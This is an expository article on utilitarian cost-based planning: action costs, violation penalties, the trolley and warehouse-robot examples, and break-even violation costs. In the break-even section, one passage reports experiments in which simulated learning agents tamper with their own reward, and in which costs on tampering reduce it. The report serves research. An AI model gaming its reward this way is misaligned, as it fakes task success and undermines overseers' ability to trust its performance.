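# Choosing between action plans by utilitarian cost, and putting numbers on ethical violations

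## Plans, action costs and the utilitarian rule of choice

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal. Mobile robots use planners to tidy rooms, and underwater vehicles use them on inspection missions. When several sequences would reach the goal, a planner usually looks for the one with the lowest cost, measured in time, effort or money. Machine ethics is a neighbouring field that studies how to make such programs respect moral norms. One of its simplest methods is to assign a cost to each breach of a norm, in the same unit as the other costs, and then look for the plan with the lowest total.

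This method combines an engineering technique, minimising a sum of costs, with utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it produces the most welfare in total. Both are fairly easy to state, but it is difficult to decide what cost to assign to an ethical violation, because a number that makes a robot behave well in one building may be a poor measure of how bad the violation is.

### States, actions, goals and plans

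*Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (Jones and Wray, 2024) presents a simulated example small enough to follow by hand. A robot patrols a maritime warehouse, represented as a grid of square cells. It must travel around the edge of the room, visit at least a set fraction of the perimeter cells and return to its starting point, all within a set number of moves. Crates block some cells completely, while cells with barrels can be crossed at half speed. The robot also has a norm that it should avoid entering a cell occupied by a person.

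To plan a patrol, a program needs a description of the situation at a given moment. This description, called a state, is a list of facts such as "the robot is in cell 3", "the robot has visited cells 1 to 3" and "there is a crate in cell 7". An action changes some of these facts. It has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. For example, the robot can move from cell 3 to cell 4 only if it is in cell 3 and there is no crate in cell 4. Afterwards, the robot is in cell 4, and cell 4 counts as visited. The goal is a condition on only some of the facts in the final state, here that the robot has visited enough of the perimeter and is back at the start. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

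*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) gives these definitions in the field's standard notation, known as STRIPS. A planning task has four parts, ⟨F, A, I, G⟩: the facts that can be true, the available actions, the facts that are true at the start, and the facts that must be true at the end. A state s is a subset of F. Performing action a in state s deletes some facts and adds others:

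γ(s, a) = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a)

A sequence of actions is a plan if the robot can perform each action in the state that the previous one produces, and if the last state contains everything in G. A plan does not have to be a good one. A patrol with three unnecessary detours is still a plan if it stays within the movement limit, and so is one that pushes past every worker on the floor.

### Additive costs and the cheapest plan

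To rank plans, a designer gives every action a cost. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, use the usual model, in which each cost is zero or more and the cost of a plan is the sum over its actions:

cost(π) = cost(a₁) + cost(a₂) + … + cost(aₙ)

The optimal plan is the one with the lowest total action cost. If every action costs 1, this is the plan with the fewest actions. In the warehouse, entering an open cell costs 1 and entering a cell with a barrel costs 2, so a patrol through twenty open cells and three barrels costs 26. This total is the task cost, which covers time, effort or money and leaves ethics aside.

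Adding costs up in this way assumes that repeating an action doesn't change its cost, so the third barrel costs as much as the first. If pushing past a person has a fixed cost, the third push also costs as much as the first, even if the robot pushes past the same person each time. A designer who disagrees has to record the earlier pushes in the state and assign later ones a higher cost.

Jones and Wray found the lowest-cost patrol with A*, a standard search method. For each partial route, A* adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, then extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete route that A* selects is guaranteed to have the lowest possible cost. Their estimate for the patrol was essentially the larger of the number of perimeter cells still needed and the distance back to the start. Adding an ethical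 charge for pushing past people can only raise a route's true cost, so the estimate still never exceeds it and the same search works.

### The act-utilitarian rule

Jeremy Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, judged every action by its tendency to increase or reduce the happiness of those whose interests are in question. He took the interest of a community to be the sum of its members' interests, and in the fourth chapter he described how to work out that sum. He started with one person affected by the act and valued each pleasure and pain it would produce in that person, first the immediate ones and then those that follow from them, taking into account how intense, lasting, certain and near each one is. He then subtracted the pains from the pleasures, did the same for everyone else affected, and added up the balances. Bentham did not expect anyone to do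 this before every moral judgement, but he thought of it as a standard that actual judgements could approach more or less closely.

Bentham's test approved any action that added more happiness than it took away. Many different patrols might pass that test, so a planner needs a stricter rule. John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* makes rightness a matter of degree: actions are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness", meaning "the greatest amount of happiness altogether" rather than the agent's own. The modern act-utilitarian rule selects only the best action (or several, if they tie), and *Acts, rules and institutions* defines the right act as the one that produces the most well-being. In the warehouse, a worker's discomfort therefore goes into the same total as any good the patrol does.

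Other versions of utilitarianism apply the test to rules or institutions instead of single acts. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) repeats an earlier survey's finding that nearly all machine-ethics systems that judge by consequences are act-utilitarian.

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, apply the rule in a planner. They assign each fact a number, positive for good and negative for bad, and value a plan by adding up the numbers for the facts that hold at the end. A plan is permissible on utilitarian grounds only if no reachable state has a higher value. One of their examples is the trolley problem, in which a train is heading for five people and a conductor can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. The five deaths count −5 and their survival +5, while the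 one death counts −1 and that person's survival +1. Diverting the train leads to a state worth 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing leads to one worth −5 + 1 = −4, so the rule forbids doing nothing.

### From utility to cost

The utilitarian aim of maximising utility can easily be restated as the planner's aim of minimising cost. Bentham remarked that adding to a person's pleasures "comes to the same thing" as reducing that person's pains. If one plan has a higher utility U than another, it has a lower value of −U, and adding the same constant K to every plan's score does not change the ranking. Maximising U is therefore the same as minimising K − U, for any fixed K.

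Adding a constant lets a designer represent benefits in the standard model, which does not allow negative costs. Keyder and Geffner did this by assigning costs to missed benefits. They were working on soft goals, which are optional outcomes worth having, and they defined a plan's utility as the value of the soft goals it achieves minus its cost. In their translation, a plan that achieves a soft goal incurs no extra cost, and a plan that skips it has the goal's full value added to its cost at the end. They proved that the new cost of any plan equals the total value of all the soft goals, which is constant, minus the plan's old utility.

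Suppose checking a fire door is worth 10 units and adds 4 moves, which cost 4 units in total, to a patrol that costs 26. The utility is 10 − 30 = −20 with the check and −26 without it. The translation instead counts the 10 units as a cost of skipping the check, so the patrol costs 30 with the check and 26 + 10 = 36 without it. The patrol with the check is better by 6 units in both calculations.

The same method works for outcomes to avoid. In one of Keyder and Geffner's examples, a utility of −10 on an unwanted combination of facts becomes an extra cost of 10 for any plan that ends with that combination. A penalty for an ethical violation can take this form, and a planner built for ordinary costs can handle it without modification.

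### Expected cost

So far every action has had one known result, but an agent often cannot be sure what will follow. It then matters whether the utilitarian rule counts the consequences that actually occur or those the agent could expect. The encyclopedia entry *Consequentialism* (2020) gives the example of someone who rescues a drowning infant who grows up to be a second Hitler. Judged by its actual results, the rescue did great harm. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) defines both versions of the rule. One adds up the utilities of the consequences the agent believes will follow, and the other adds up the utilities of those that do follow. Only the first can be used to choose a plan, because the agent has to choose before the results occur.

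The expected cost of an action is the average of its possible costs, with each one weighted by its probability. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, work through a case in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he takes it, there is a 0.6 chance that both live, a 0.15 chance that only Hal dies, a 0.15 chance that only Carla dies, and a 0.1 chance that both die. With a cost of 10 per death, the expected cost of taking the insulin is:

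0.6 × 0 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 5

If Hal waits instead, he has a 0.4 chance of surviving each of the two hours until his next delivery, and so a 0.16 chance of surviving both. The expected cost of waiting is 0.84 × 10 = 8.4. On these numbers, he should take the insulin. The theft adds nothing to the total because the calculation counts only deaths. Kolker and colleagues do not endorse the rule as a complete guide, partly because it requires a single number for every outcome and there is no agreed way to choose it.

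### The total-cost formula

These pieces combine into one formula:

**total cost = task cost + c × number of violations**

A violation is an act or outcome in a plan that breaks a stated ethical norm. Each violation adds c, the violation cost, to the plan's total cost. c has the same unit as the task cost, which in the warehouse is a move, so setting c to 5 makes one push past a worker count as much as five extra moves. A patrol of 26 moves that enters two occupied cells has a total cost of 26 + 2c. Jones and Wray apply the formula one cell at a time, so the cost of entering an occupied cell is the cost of entering an empty one plus a fixed amount for the person. When the agent is unsure whether a cell will be occupied, expected values replace known ones, so a cell that a person occupies one time in four counts as a quarter of a violation.

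The formula has precedents in planning work unrelated to ethics. PDDL3, a widely used language for describing planning problems, lets a modeller multiply a weight by a term called "is-violated" and include the result in the quantity the planner minimises. Ethical planning of this kind uses moral norms in place of ordinary preferences.

The formula is utilitarian in form, because any task cost or violation can be traded against any other. However large c is, a big enough saving in task cost will outweigh a violation, and enough small violations will add up to a grave one. Kolker and colleagues point out that if an injury counts −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which most people would not accept. Mill might not have accepted it either, since he held that people who know both higher and lower pleasures would not give up some of the higher ones for any quantity of the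 lower.

In other respects the formula falls short of utilitarianism. It compares only plans that reach the goal, whereas an act-utilitarian would also ask whether the robot should be patrolling at all. (Krarup and colleagues do check this. Their procedure declares the task impermissible if the goal is not met in the best reachable state.) The formula also does not require c to measure anyone's well-being. *Introduction to Utilitarianism* lists welfarism, the view that the value of an outcome depends entirely on the well-being of the individuals in it, among the theory's defining elements. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point out more generally that the "utilities" in a program may record only what people prefer, and that people can prefer things out of prejudice.

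In the warehouse robot example, Jones and Wray let the user choose the cost of entering an occupied cell. They observe that a robot can learn the cost of a barrel by driving past one, but that the right cost for breaking a norm is much harder to estimate. In their account, the barrel's cost should reflect how difficult the movement is, while the cost for a person reflects how strongly to enforce a social norm. This second kind of cost can be useful without measuring any loss of welfare, and the formula doesn't determine whether it should measure one.

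A hard constraint, by contrast, rules out an action or plan regardless of its benefits. With a hard constraint against entering occupied cells, the robot would never push past anyone, even if that meant failing to complete the patrol.

Using the total-cost formula involves three tasks. The first is to map moral judgements to costs by deciding what counts as a violation and which actions or outcomes should incur a cost. The second is to check how the costs affect the planner's choices, since changing c alone was enough to send Jones and Wray's robot along a different route. The third is to calibrate the violation costs to match moral weight, that is, how much each violation ought to count against other considerations.

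## Deciding what counts as a violation and where to attach its cost

A norm such as "do not push past people" is clear enough for a warehouse worker, but a planner needs a test it can apply to every plan it considers. The designer has to decide which actions, facts or events break the norm, and in what circumstances. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a self-driving car that could take an unauthorised shortcut. There may be good reason to take it if a passenger urgently needs a hospital, but on a leisure trip the car should probably keep to the traffic rules.

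A designer can count the shortcut as a violation only when there is no emergency, or count it every time and let the value of an early arrival outweigh the cost in an emergency. The car may take the same route under both models, but they differ if there is also a legal route that takes only slightly longer. Under the first model, the shortcut has no cost in an emergency, so the car takes it to save a few seconds. Under the second, the shortcut still has a cost, so the car takes the legal route unless the time saved is worth more than that cost.

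### Actions, final facts and events along the way

The simplest option is to attach the cost to an action. If the norm forbids lying, the designer adds c to the cost of every action that involves telling a lie, and any planner that handles action costs can then choose a plan. The agent doesn't have to predict the lie's consequences, since it knows what it is about to say. This choice also suits the moral view that lying is wrong even when it leaves nobody worse off.

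The description of an action has to be detailed enough to show the violation. If moving to cell 4 breaks a norm only when a person is standing there, the designer has to split the move into two versions with different costs. Omissions are harder to handle because if the robot notices a chemical leak and doesn't report it, the plan contains no action to attach the cost to.

A designer can instead attach the cost to a fact in the final state, such as "a worker is hurt". This covers every way of bringing about the harm, including combinations of actions that look harmless. Suppose a robot leaves a crate in front of each of a room's two exits. Either crate alone would leave a way out, but together they trap everyone inside. A cost on "no exit is clear" applies only in the dangerous case, whereas a fixed cost on each crate would be too high for one crate or too low for two. *On the Computational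 Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) states the general principle that the value of doing several things together need not equal the sum of the values of doing each one alone.

The final state does not record how the agent got there. If the robot injures a worker who recovers before the patrol ends, nobody is hurt in the final state, so the injury adds no cost. Pushing past someone usually leaves no trace. For such norms, the designer needs to attach the cost to an event along the way. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extends the planning language PDDL so that a modeller can place strict or optional constraints on the states a plan passes through as well as on its goals. Grandi (2022) expresses an agent's goals and values in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds at different times. A designer can also treat an omission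 as an event, such as "the leak went unreported for five minutes".

This is the most flexible of the options, but the planner has to keep a record of what happened. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, suggest adding a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true. For example, "a worker has been hurt" still holds when the planner evaluates the final state, even if the worker has recovered by then. Each fact of this kind doubles the number of possible states, because every original state can now occur with or without it.

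### Once, each time or by amount

The designer also has to decide how many times to add the cost of a violation, c. Suppose c is 5 moves, and a patrol pushes past one worker twice and another once. Adding c once for breaking the norm at all raises the patrol's cost by 5, adding it for each worker raises the cost by 10, and adding it for each push raises the cost by 15.

Adding a violation's cost only once per plan suits norms where the first breach does all the damage, such as the norm against revealing a secret. It works badly for pushing, because a plan with many pushes gets the same violation cost as a plan with one. The total-cost formula adds the cost for every occurrence, so each further push raises the plan's total.

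Counting violations requires a definition of one occurrence, though, and modelers can set that definition unintentionally when they choose the model's structure. Suppose the robot blocks a worker's path for four seconds. A program that counts a violation each time it updates the state will count four if it updates every second and eight if it updates every half-second.

Setting the cost by amount avoids this problem. The designer sets a cost per second of delay, per litre spilt or per person hurt, and the total no longer depends on how finely the program divides time. However, the cost then grows in proportion to the amount, so blocking a fire exit for ten minutes costs ten times as much as blocking it for one, and delaying ten people for a minute costs as much as delaying one person for ten. If that seems wrong, the designer can make the cost rise more steeply, but the planner then has to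 keep track of the amount so far.

### A utility function on actions and facts

Krarup and colleagues took their utilitarian test, which compares a plan's final state with every other reachable state, from Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel. In both versions, a utility function u assigns a number to every action as well as to every fact:

u: A ∪ F → ℝ

A and F are again the actions and facts, and ℝ is the set of real numbers. A negative number means morally bad, zero neutral and a positive number good. (Krarup and colleagues state this correctly in prose, but the sign in their printed formula for "bad" is the wrong way round.) In symbols, the value of a state s is:

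u(s) = Σ u(f), for every fact f that is true in s

A plan that ends in state sₙ passes the test if u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every reachable state s′. The values assigned to actions are used instead in a separate deontological test, which evaluates acts by their own nature and permits a plan only if none of its actions has a negative value.

In the original trolley model, the tram moves by itself at fixed times, so the lever helps only if the agent pulls it at the start. Krarup and colleagues reduced the problem to three facts (five people will die, one person will die, the decision has been made) and two actions, pulling the lever and refraining. Lindner and colleagues also modelled the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop the tram is to push a man off a bridge into its path. The values for both cases are as follows.

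| Choice | Five people | One person | Final state | Value of the act itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | +5 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Refrain from pulling | −5 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| Push the man | +5 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Do not push | −5 | +1 | −4 | 0 |

The final states have the same values in both cases, so the utilitarian test requires pulling the lever in one and pushing the man in the other. The deontological test permits pulling the lever but forbids pushing the man because of the −1 in the last column.

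Unlike the total-cost formula, this test does not count the length of a plan, so a patrol of 300 moves is as permissible as one of 30 if both lead to equally good final states. A designer who also cares about time has to add the task cost to the calculation.

### Charging twice for the same wrong

In the footbridge model, both the push and the man's death have a value of −1. This causes no trouble as long as each test uses only its own numbers. But if a designer turns every negative number into a cost and adds them up, pushing the man costs 1 for the push and 1 for his death.

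With five people on the track, the planner selects the push whether or not the push itself counts as a violation, since pushing costs at most 2 and not pushing costs 5. With two people on the track, if only deaths count, pushing costs 1 and not pushing costs 2, so the planner still selects the push. If the push counts as well, both choices cost 2 and the planner is indifferent. By counting the push, the designer has made pushing one person to their death as costly as letting two people die, possibly without intending to.

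Whether this is a mistake depends on what the cost of the push represents. To find out, the designer can imagine that the man falls but lands unharmed. If pushing him would still deserve the full cost, perhaps because it is an assault, the two costs represent separate wrongs and the designer can add them. If the push was given a cost only because pushing people off bridges tends to kill them, the designer has counted the death twice. Lindner and colleagues let the modeller decide whether the values of actions and facts should agree, and note that a modeller may sometimes want them to differ.

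The trolley values contain a less obvious kind of double counting. Each death counts −1 and each survival counts +1, so a person who dies instead of surviving lowers the total by 2. The gap between pulling and refraining is therefore 8, although pulling saves only four more lives. This doubling doesn't affect the ranking if the planner compares only lives. But once the designer adds the number of moves to the total, saving a life outweighs twice as many moves as it would if only deaths were counted. It is safer to assign a value to either the death or the survival, but not both.

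### Judging whole plans instead of single steps

Instead of adding up costs, a planner can filter a plan one step at a time. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) implements this in a small logic program written in Prolog. The program extends a plan only with actions whose results pass an ethical test. When the test case includes an extra action that brings about an unacceptable fact, the program finds no additional ethical plans. Such a filter is quick to apply, and a user can easily see why it rejected an action.

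Lindner and colleagues explain why judging each action separately doesn't work for a utilitarian. The agent may never do anything that makes matters temporarily worse, even if that step is necessary for a much better result.

Suppose a crate is blocking the main exit of the warehouse, and the designer values this blockage at −10. The robot can move the crate into a storage bay only by briefly blocking the side exit as well, which adds −3. The value of the state goes from −10 to −13 and then to 0. A rule against lowering this value would stop the robot at the first step and leave the main exit blocked. A planner that evaluates the whole plan can accept the temporary loss.

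The final-state test has the opposite weakness. It gives the plan a value of 0 whether the side exit is blocked for ten seconds or for an hour, because the exit is clear at the end. Lindner and colleagues make the modeller responsible for carrying such facts forward to the final state. The total-cost formula can handle both problems if the designer assigns a cost to the event of blocking the side exit. The plan then has an extra cost of 3, which the planner weighs against the cost of 10 that the plan avoids by clearing the main exit.

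### How hard it is to check a plan

A program can show that a plan is impermissible on utilitarian grounds by finding one better state that the agent could have reached, but to show that a plan is permissible, it has to establish that no reachable state is better.

Krarup and colleagues do this by working down from the best possible state. Their procedure lists every combination of facts and uses a planner to check whether any plan reaches the one with the highest value. If none does, it checks the next best, and so on. In the trolley problem, the best state is the one in which nobody dies, worth 6, but no plan reaches it. The next best is worth 4, and pulling the lever reaches it. With three facts there are only eight combinations to check, but with 30 there are more than a billion.

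Lindner and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this kind of growth in general, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. They showed that checking utilitarian permissibility is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The running time of every known method can grow exponentially.

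The proof shows that a program for checking permissibility could also determine whether any planning task has a solution. It adds two rewards to the task, each worth 1, and gives everything else a value of 0. The agent can collect the first reward at any time, but can collect the second only after reaching the task's original goal. A plan that collects just the first reward ends in a state worth 1, so it is impermissible exactly when the agent could have reached a state worth 2, which is possible only if the original task has a solution. Checking whether a plan is permissible is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a planning task has a solution, which is PSPACE-complete.

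Other ethical tests are easier. The deontological test only requires a program to go through the plan once, looking for actions with a negative value. Lindner and colleagues also studied a do-no-harm principle, under which a plan is impermissible if leaving out some of its actions would have avoided a harm in the final state. A plan with 20 actions has about a million possible sets of actions to leave out. They proved that checking a plan against this principle is co-NP-complete, so again nobody expects to find a method that is fast in every case.

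These results concern the worst case, and small problems can still be easy. Stenseke counts the possibilities for an agent that can perform each available action at most once. Four actions give 15 sets of actions, or 64 sequences if order matters, and a computer can evaluate all of them immediately. Ten actions give nearly ten million sequences. Stenseke concludes from results of this kind that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is less of a problem for a patrol robot than it sounds, because with additive costs, a search method such as A* can discard most routes without examining them fully. Finding the lowest-cost plan is also hard in general even without ethical costs.

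The difficulty matters most when the program has to stop early. It can then return the lowest-cost plan it has found, but it cannot guarantee that no better plan exists. The robot may push past a worker because the search ran out of time before finding a clear route, even if the designer set the violation cost correctly.

### Penalties for norms and soft goals

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, attach costs directly to norms. Each norm states whether it is an obligation or a prohibition, which action triggers it, which action it concerns, how long it applies and what penalty follows if the agent breaks it. The value of a plan is the total value of the goals it achieves minus the penalties for the norms it violates:

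utility(π) = Σ v(g) − Σ c(n)

Their example is a software agent that helps plan the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. The agent must not build a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock, and each violation carries a penalty of 5. If it detects poison in the water, it must stop the supply within 2 time units or incur a penalty of 10. They compare three plans. The first only runs the hospital and scores 25. The second achieves both goals but breaks the shelter rule twice, so it scores 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33. The third achieves both without breaking any rule and scores 43.

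The agent chooses the third plan. If that plan were not available, it would choose the second over the first and break the rule in order to build the camp. Shams and colleagues intend this, arguing that an agent may be better off violating a norm if complying would prevent it from achieving an important goal or following a more important norm.

Because the model has deadlines, it can represent omissions, which a cost on actions alone cannot. The total cost also depends on what triggers the rule. Each detected shock creates a new instance of the rule, so an agent that detects two shocks and then builds one shelter too soon incurs a total cost of 10 for a single building. That may be right if each shock adds to the danger, but it is double counting if the second detection only confirms the first. The rule about water has a worse problem. It applies only after the agent has detected poison,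 and the example does not require the agent to test the water, so the agent can avoid the obligation by never testing. A designer who is worried about people drinking poisoned water should attach the cost to that outcome instead.

Jedwabny (2021), in *Generating preferred plans with ethical features*, shows how to convert ethical rules into soft goals in PDDL. The modeller writes the rules, which express preferences between morally significant features of a plan. Soft goals are the optional outcomes that Keyder and Geffner translated into ordinary costs. In the warehouse, the designer could add a soft goal that no worker has been pushed and give it a value of 5, which a patrol loses if it pushes a worker.

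For a single violation, a penalty of 5 and a lost soft goal worth 5 rank plans the same way. They differ when the robot violates the norm repeatedly. Penalties for each instance of a norm add up, but a plan can fail to meet a soft goal only once, so a second push adds no further loss unless the designer adds a separate goal for each worker.

Zhong, Song and Pagnucco's system uses Jedwabny's later work to turn ethical rules into action costs. A large language model first proposes rules for a specific planning problem, based on general principles such as privacy or beneficence. Each rule has positive or negative features, such as dishonesty, and the user rates the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. After the user reviews the rules and the code, the system converts the rules into action costs and passes them to Fast Downward, a general-purpose planner. It then displays the resulting plan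 next to the one the planner finds without the rules, so the user can see what difference the rules made. Zhong and colleagues report that code generation succeeded 82.2% of the time in an earlier test with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, so the user still has to check that each cost is attached to the right action.

### When a cost on an act stands in for harm

A utilitarian can object to attaching a cost to an act itself. If only consequences matter, a lie or a push is bad only because of the harm it causes, so the cost should be attached to that harm. On this view, a cost on the act is at best an estimate of the average harm such acts cause. If one push in 50 injures someone, and an injury counts as much as 250 moves, the expected harm of a push is 250 ÷ 50 = 5 moves, so the designer sets c to 5.

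There are good utilitarian reasons to use such a proxy. Stenseke points out that an agent that judges actions by their consequences has to predict them, and a patrol robot may be unable to tell which push will injure someone. Some consequences also come too late to appear in the plan's final state, as when a lie damages people's trust in the robot weeks after the plan has ended. A cost on the lie itself can represent such harm even though the model leaves it out.

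The proxy is misleading when the harm varies between cases. Suppose one push in 5 causes an injury in the loading bay, where people carry glass, but only one in 500 does in a wide corridor. The expected harm of a push is then 50 moves in the loading bay and half a move in the corridor. Now suppose the robot must choose between two routes of equal length, one with a single push in the loading bay and the other with two pushes in the corridor. With a fixed c of 5, the pushes add 5 to the cost of the loading bay route and 10 to the cost of the corridor route. The planner therefore chooses the loading bay, even though the expected harm there is 50 moves, compared with 1 in the corridor.

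A planner searches for plans with a low cost, and some plans have a low cost only because the designer forgot to assign a cost to something. If pushing has a cost but blocking a fire exit does not, the robot may wait in front of the exit until the workers have passed. Attaching the cost to harm reduces this problem if the model can predict the harm. When the model can predict only part of it, the designer can attach a cost to that part and leave a smaller cost on the act to cover the rest. Keeping the full cost on the act would count the predictable harm twice.

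Someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself will not accept that the cost assigned to a lie is a proxy for the harm it does. If new evidence shows that a certain kind of lie harms nobody, even in the long run, a utilitarian designer should reduce its cost to zero, but a designer who objects to the lie itself has no reason to change the number.

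## How the size of the cost decides which plan is chosen

After deciding what counts as a violation and where to attach its cost, a designer still has to choose a value for c. Jones and Wray tried several values in their warehouse patrol. The robot's route depended on the room's layout as much as on c, so the same value could make it go around people in one room and push past them in another.

### The warehouse experiment

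In the smallest example, one person stands in the robot's way. Going around the person costs 4 moves, while going straight through costs 2 moves plus c. With c = 1, the direct route costs 3 and the robot takes it. With c = 3, the direct route costs 5 and the robot goes around.

A full patrol is harder to predict, because a detour can also change how many perimeter cells the robot covers and which other people it meets. Jones and Wray designed two layouts. In the easy one, the robot goes around people once c exceeds 4. In the hard one, avoiding people makes the patrol much longer, so the robot does this only once c exceeds 8. A robot with c = 5 would avoid people in the easy layout but not in the hard one. Jones and Wray think this is reasonable for a norm of courtesy, which they would not enforce when compliance has a very high utilitarian cost.

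The table below shows their main results. "Decisions" are the processing cycles of Soar, the software architecture that runs the planner. The last row for each layout includes a repair explained later.

| Layout | Method | Decisions | People avoided | Patrol completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | c = 2 | 587 | No | Yes |
| Easy | c = 9 | 5,915 | Yes | Yes |
| Easy | Hard constraint | 5,055 | Yes | Yes |
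| Easy | c = 2, with replanning | 6,928 | Yes | Yes |
| Hard | c = 5 | 1,448 | No | Yes |
| Hard | c = 9 | 14,654 | No | Yes |
| Hard | Hard constraint | 3,639 | Yes, by not moving | No |
| Hard | Hard constraint, relaxed | 3,913 | No | Yes |

In the second row for the hard layout, the robot still pushed past people at c = 9, above the threshold of 8. It evidently had too few moves for the long way round, since the robot with a hard constraint found no permitted route and stayed where it was. The threshold applies only if the robot has enough moves for that route, as Jones and Wray note. Raising c cannot make a route available when the move limit rules it out.

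Raising c also made planning slower. In the easy layout, the number of decisions rose tenfold between c = 2 and c = 9. In the hard layout, it rose tenfold between c = 5 and c = 9, even though the robot pushed past people at both values.

*Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs* (Wilt and Ruml, 2011) gives a likely reason. Wilt and Ruml tested A* on a puzzle in which a program sorts a row of ten numbers by repeatedly reversing the first few. A* had to extend 69 partial solutions when every reversal cost 1, and 3,711 when a reversal cost the sum of the numbers it moved.

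A* extends the route with the lowest estimated total cost first, and its estimate for the patrol does not account for people. If the best available route includes a push that costs 9, A* first has to try many routes that avoid the push by making a few extra moves. Suppose the estimate is too low by ε, the lowest action cost is δ, and b actions with that cost are always available. Wilt and Ruml prove that, under a mild condition on the estimate, the search then includes at least b^(ε/2δ) extra partial routes, unless it can discard some as repeats or dead ends. With three moves of cost 1 available at each step, raising the error from 5 to 9 multiplies this minimum by 3² = 9. This is close to the tenfold increase in the warehouse, but the match is partly luck, since many routes on a grid lead to the same cells and A* discards the repeats. Jones and Wray did not test this explanation.

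### The hard constraint and two repairs

To impose the hard constraint, Jones and Wray changed one line of the search to make a move into an occupied cell illegal, like a move into a wall. In the easy layout, the robot avoided people and completed its patrol, just as it did with c = 9. The search took fewer decisions because it never evaluated a route through a person. A very high c has almost the same effect as a hard constraint when a clear route exists. When none exists, the robot with a high c pushes past someone, while the robot with the constraint abandons the patrol.

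Jones and Wray were not fully satisfied with either method. With a low c, the robot pushed past a person to save a few moves even when it had moves to spare. With the constraint, it could fail at a patrol that might matter more than someone's personal space. They added a fix for each problem.

The first repair applies when the planned route enters an occupied cell and c is 4 or less. If the robot has moves to spare, the program plans again with c = 5 and keeps the new route if the patrol still succeeds. In the easy layout, a robot with c = 2 then went around people, although planning twice took more decisions than using c = 9 from the start. The threshold of 4 comes from the easy layout, so in a building where avoiding each person takes 6 extra moves, raising c to 5 would change nothing. The repair also overrides the user's setting, because a robot deliberately set to c = 1 acts as if c were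 5 whenever it has time.

The second repair relaxes the hard constraint one person at a time. In the hard layout, the route that avoids everyone takes 30 moves, so a limit of 29 rules it out. The program then looks for a route that disturbs at most one person, and would allow two only if that search also failed. In the run shown in the table, the extra search added just 274 decisions. This rule doesn't weigh moves against people. The robot accepts any detour within the limit, however long, but tightening the limit by one move can make it push past someone.

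The evidence for both repairs comes from a few simulated runs in rooms designed for the purpose. Jones and Wray have not compared the routes with the ones people would choose.

### The break-even cost

The thresholds of 4 and 8 follow from a short calculation. Suppose plan 1 has task cost t₁ and v₁ violations, while plan 2 takes longer but has fewer violations. Their totals are equal when

t₁ + c × v₁ = t₂ + c × v₂

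Solving for c gives the break-even cost:

**c\* = (t₂ − t₁) ÷ (v₁ − v₂)**

The threshold c\* is the extra task cost divided by the number of violations avoided. When the cost per violation, c, is below c\*, the planner chooses the faster plan, and when c is above it, the plan with fewer violations. In the one-person example, the detour takes 2 extra moves and avoids one violation, so c\* is 2. A threshold of 4 in the easy layout means the robot has to make 4 extra moves for each person it avoids. When c equals c\*, the totals are equal, and the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. Jones and Wray's robot pushes past people at c = 4.

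The same calculation works when the robot would lose a benefit instead of time. In the earthquake example of Shams and colleagues, if the plan that breaks no rules is unavailable, the agent can organise the camp, worth 18, only by breaking the shelter rule twice. The break-even penalty is therefore 18 ÷ 2 = 9 per violation. The agent organises the camp at the actual penalty of 5, but would leave the survivors without one at a penalty of 10.

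Health economists use this ratio to compare treatments. *Cost-effectiveness of early detection of breast cancer in Catalonia (Spain)* defines the "incremental cost-effectiveness ratio" as the extra cost of an intervention divided by its extra effect. A health service then compares the ratio with the most it will pay for one more unit of benefit. That maximum plays the same role as c.

For agents that learn by trial and error, the break-even cost is a rougher guide. In the experiments reported in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), simulated agents learning a task with a locked door could also tamper with their own reward. With no cost on tampering, 1 of 20 trained agents solved the task. At a cost of 0.01, just below the calculated break-even cost, 3 did. At costs of 0.1 and 1, both above it, all 20 did. The agents learned faster at 1 than at 0.1, so setting the cost well above the break-even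 point still helped. A planner that reliably finds the lowest-cost plan does not benefit from a wider margin and, as the warehouse results show, may take longer to plan with one.

### Four plans and three ranges

With more than two plans, the designer has to know which pairs to compare. Suppose the robot has four possible patrols:

| Plan | Task cost | Violations | Total cost | Total at c = 1 | Total at c = 4 | Total at c = 8 |
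|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 10 + 3c | **13** | 22 | 34 |
| B | 14 | 1 | 14 + c | 15 | **18** | 22 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | **20** |
| D | 13 | 2 | 13 + 2c | 15 | 21 | 29 |

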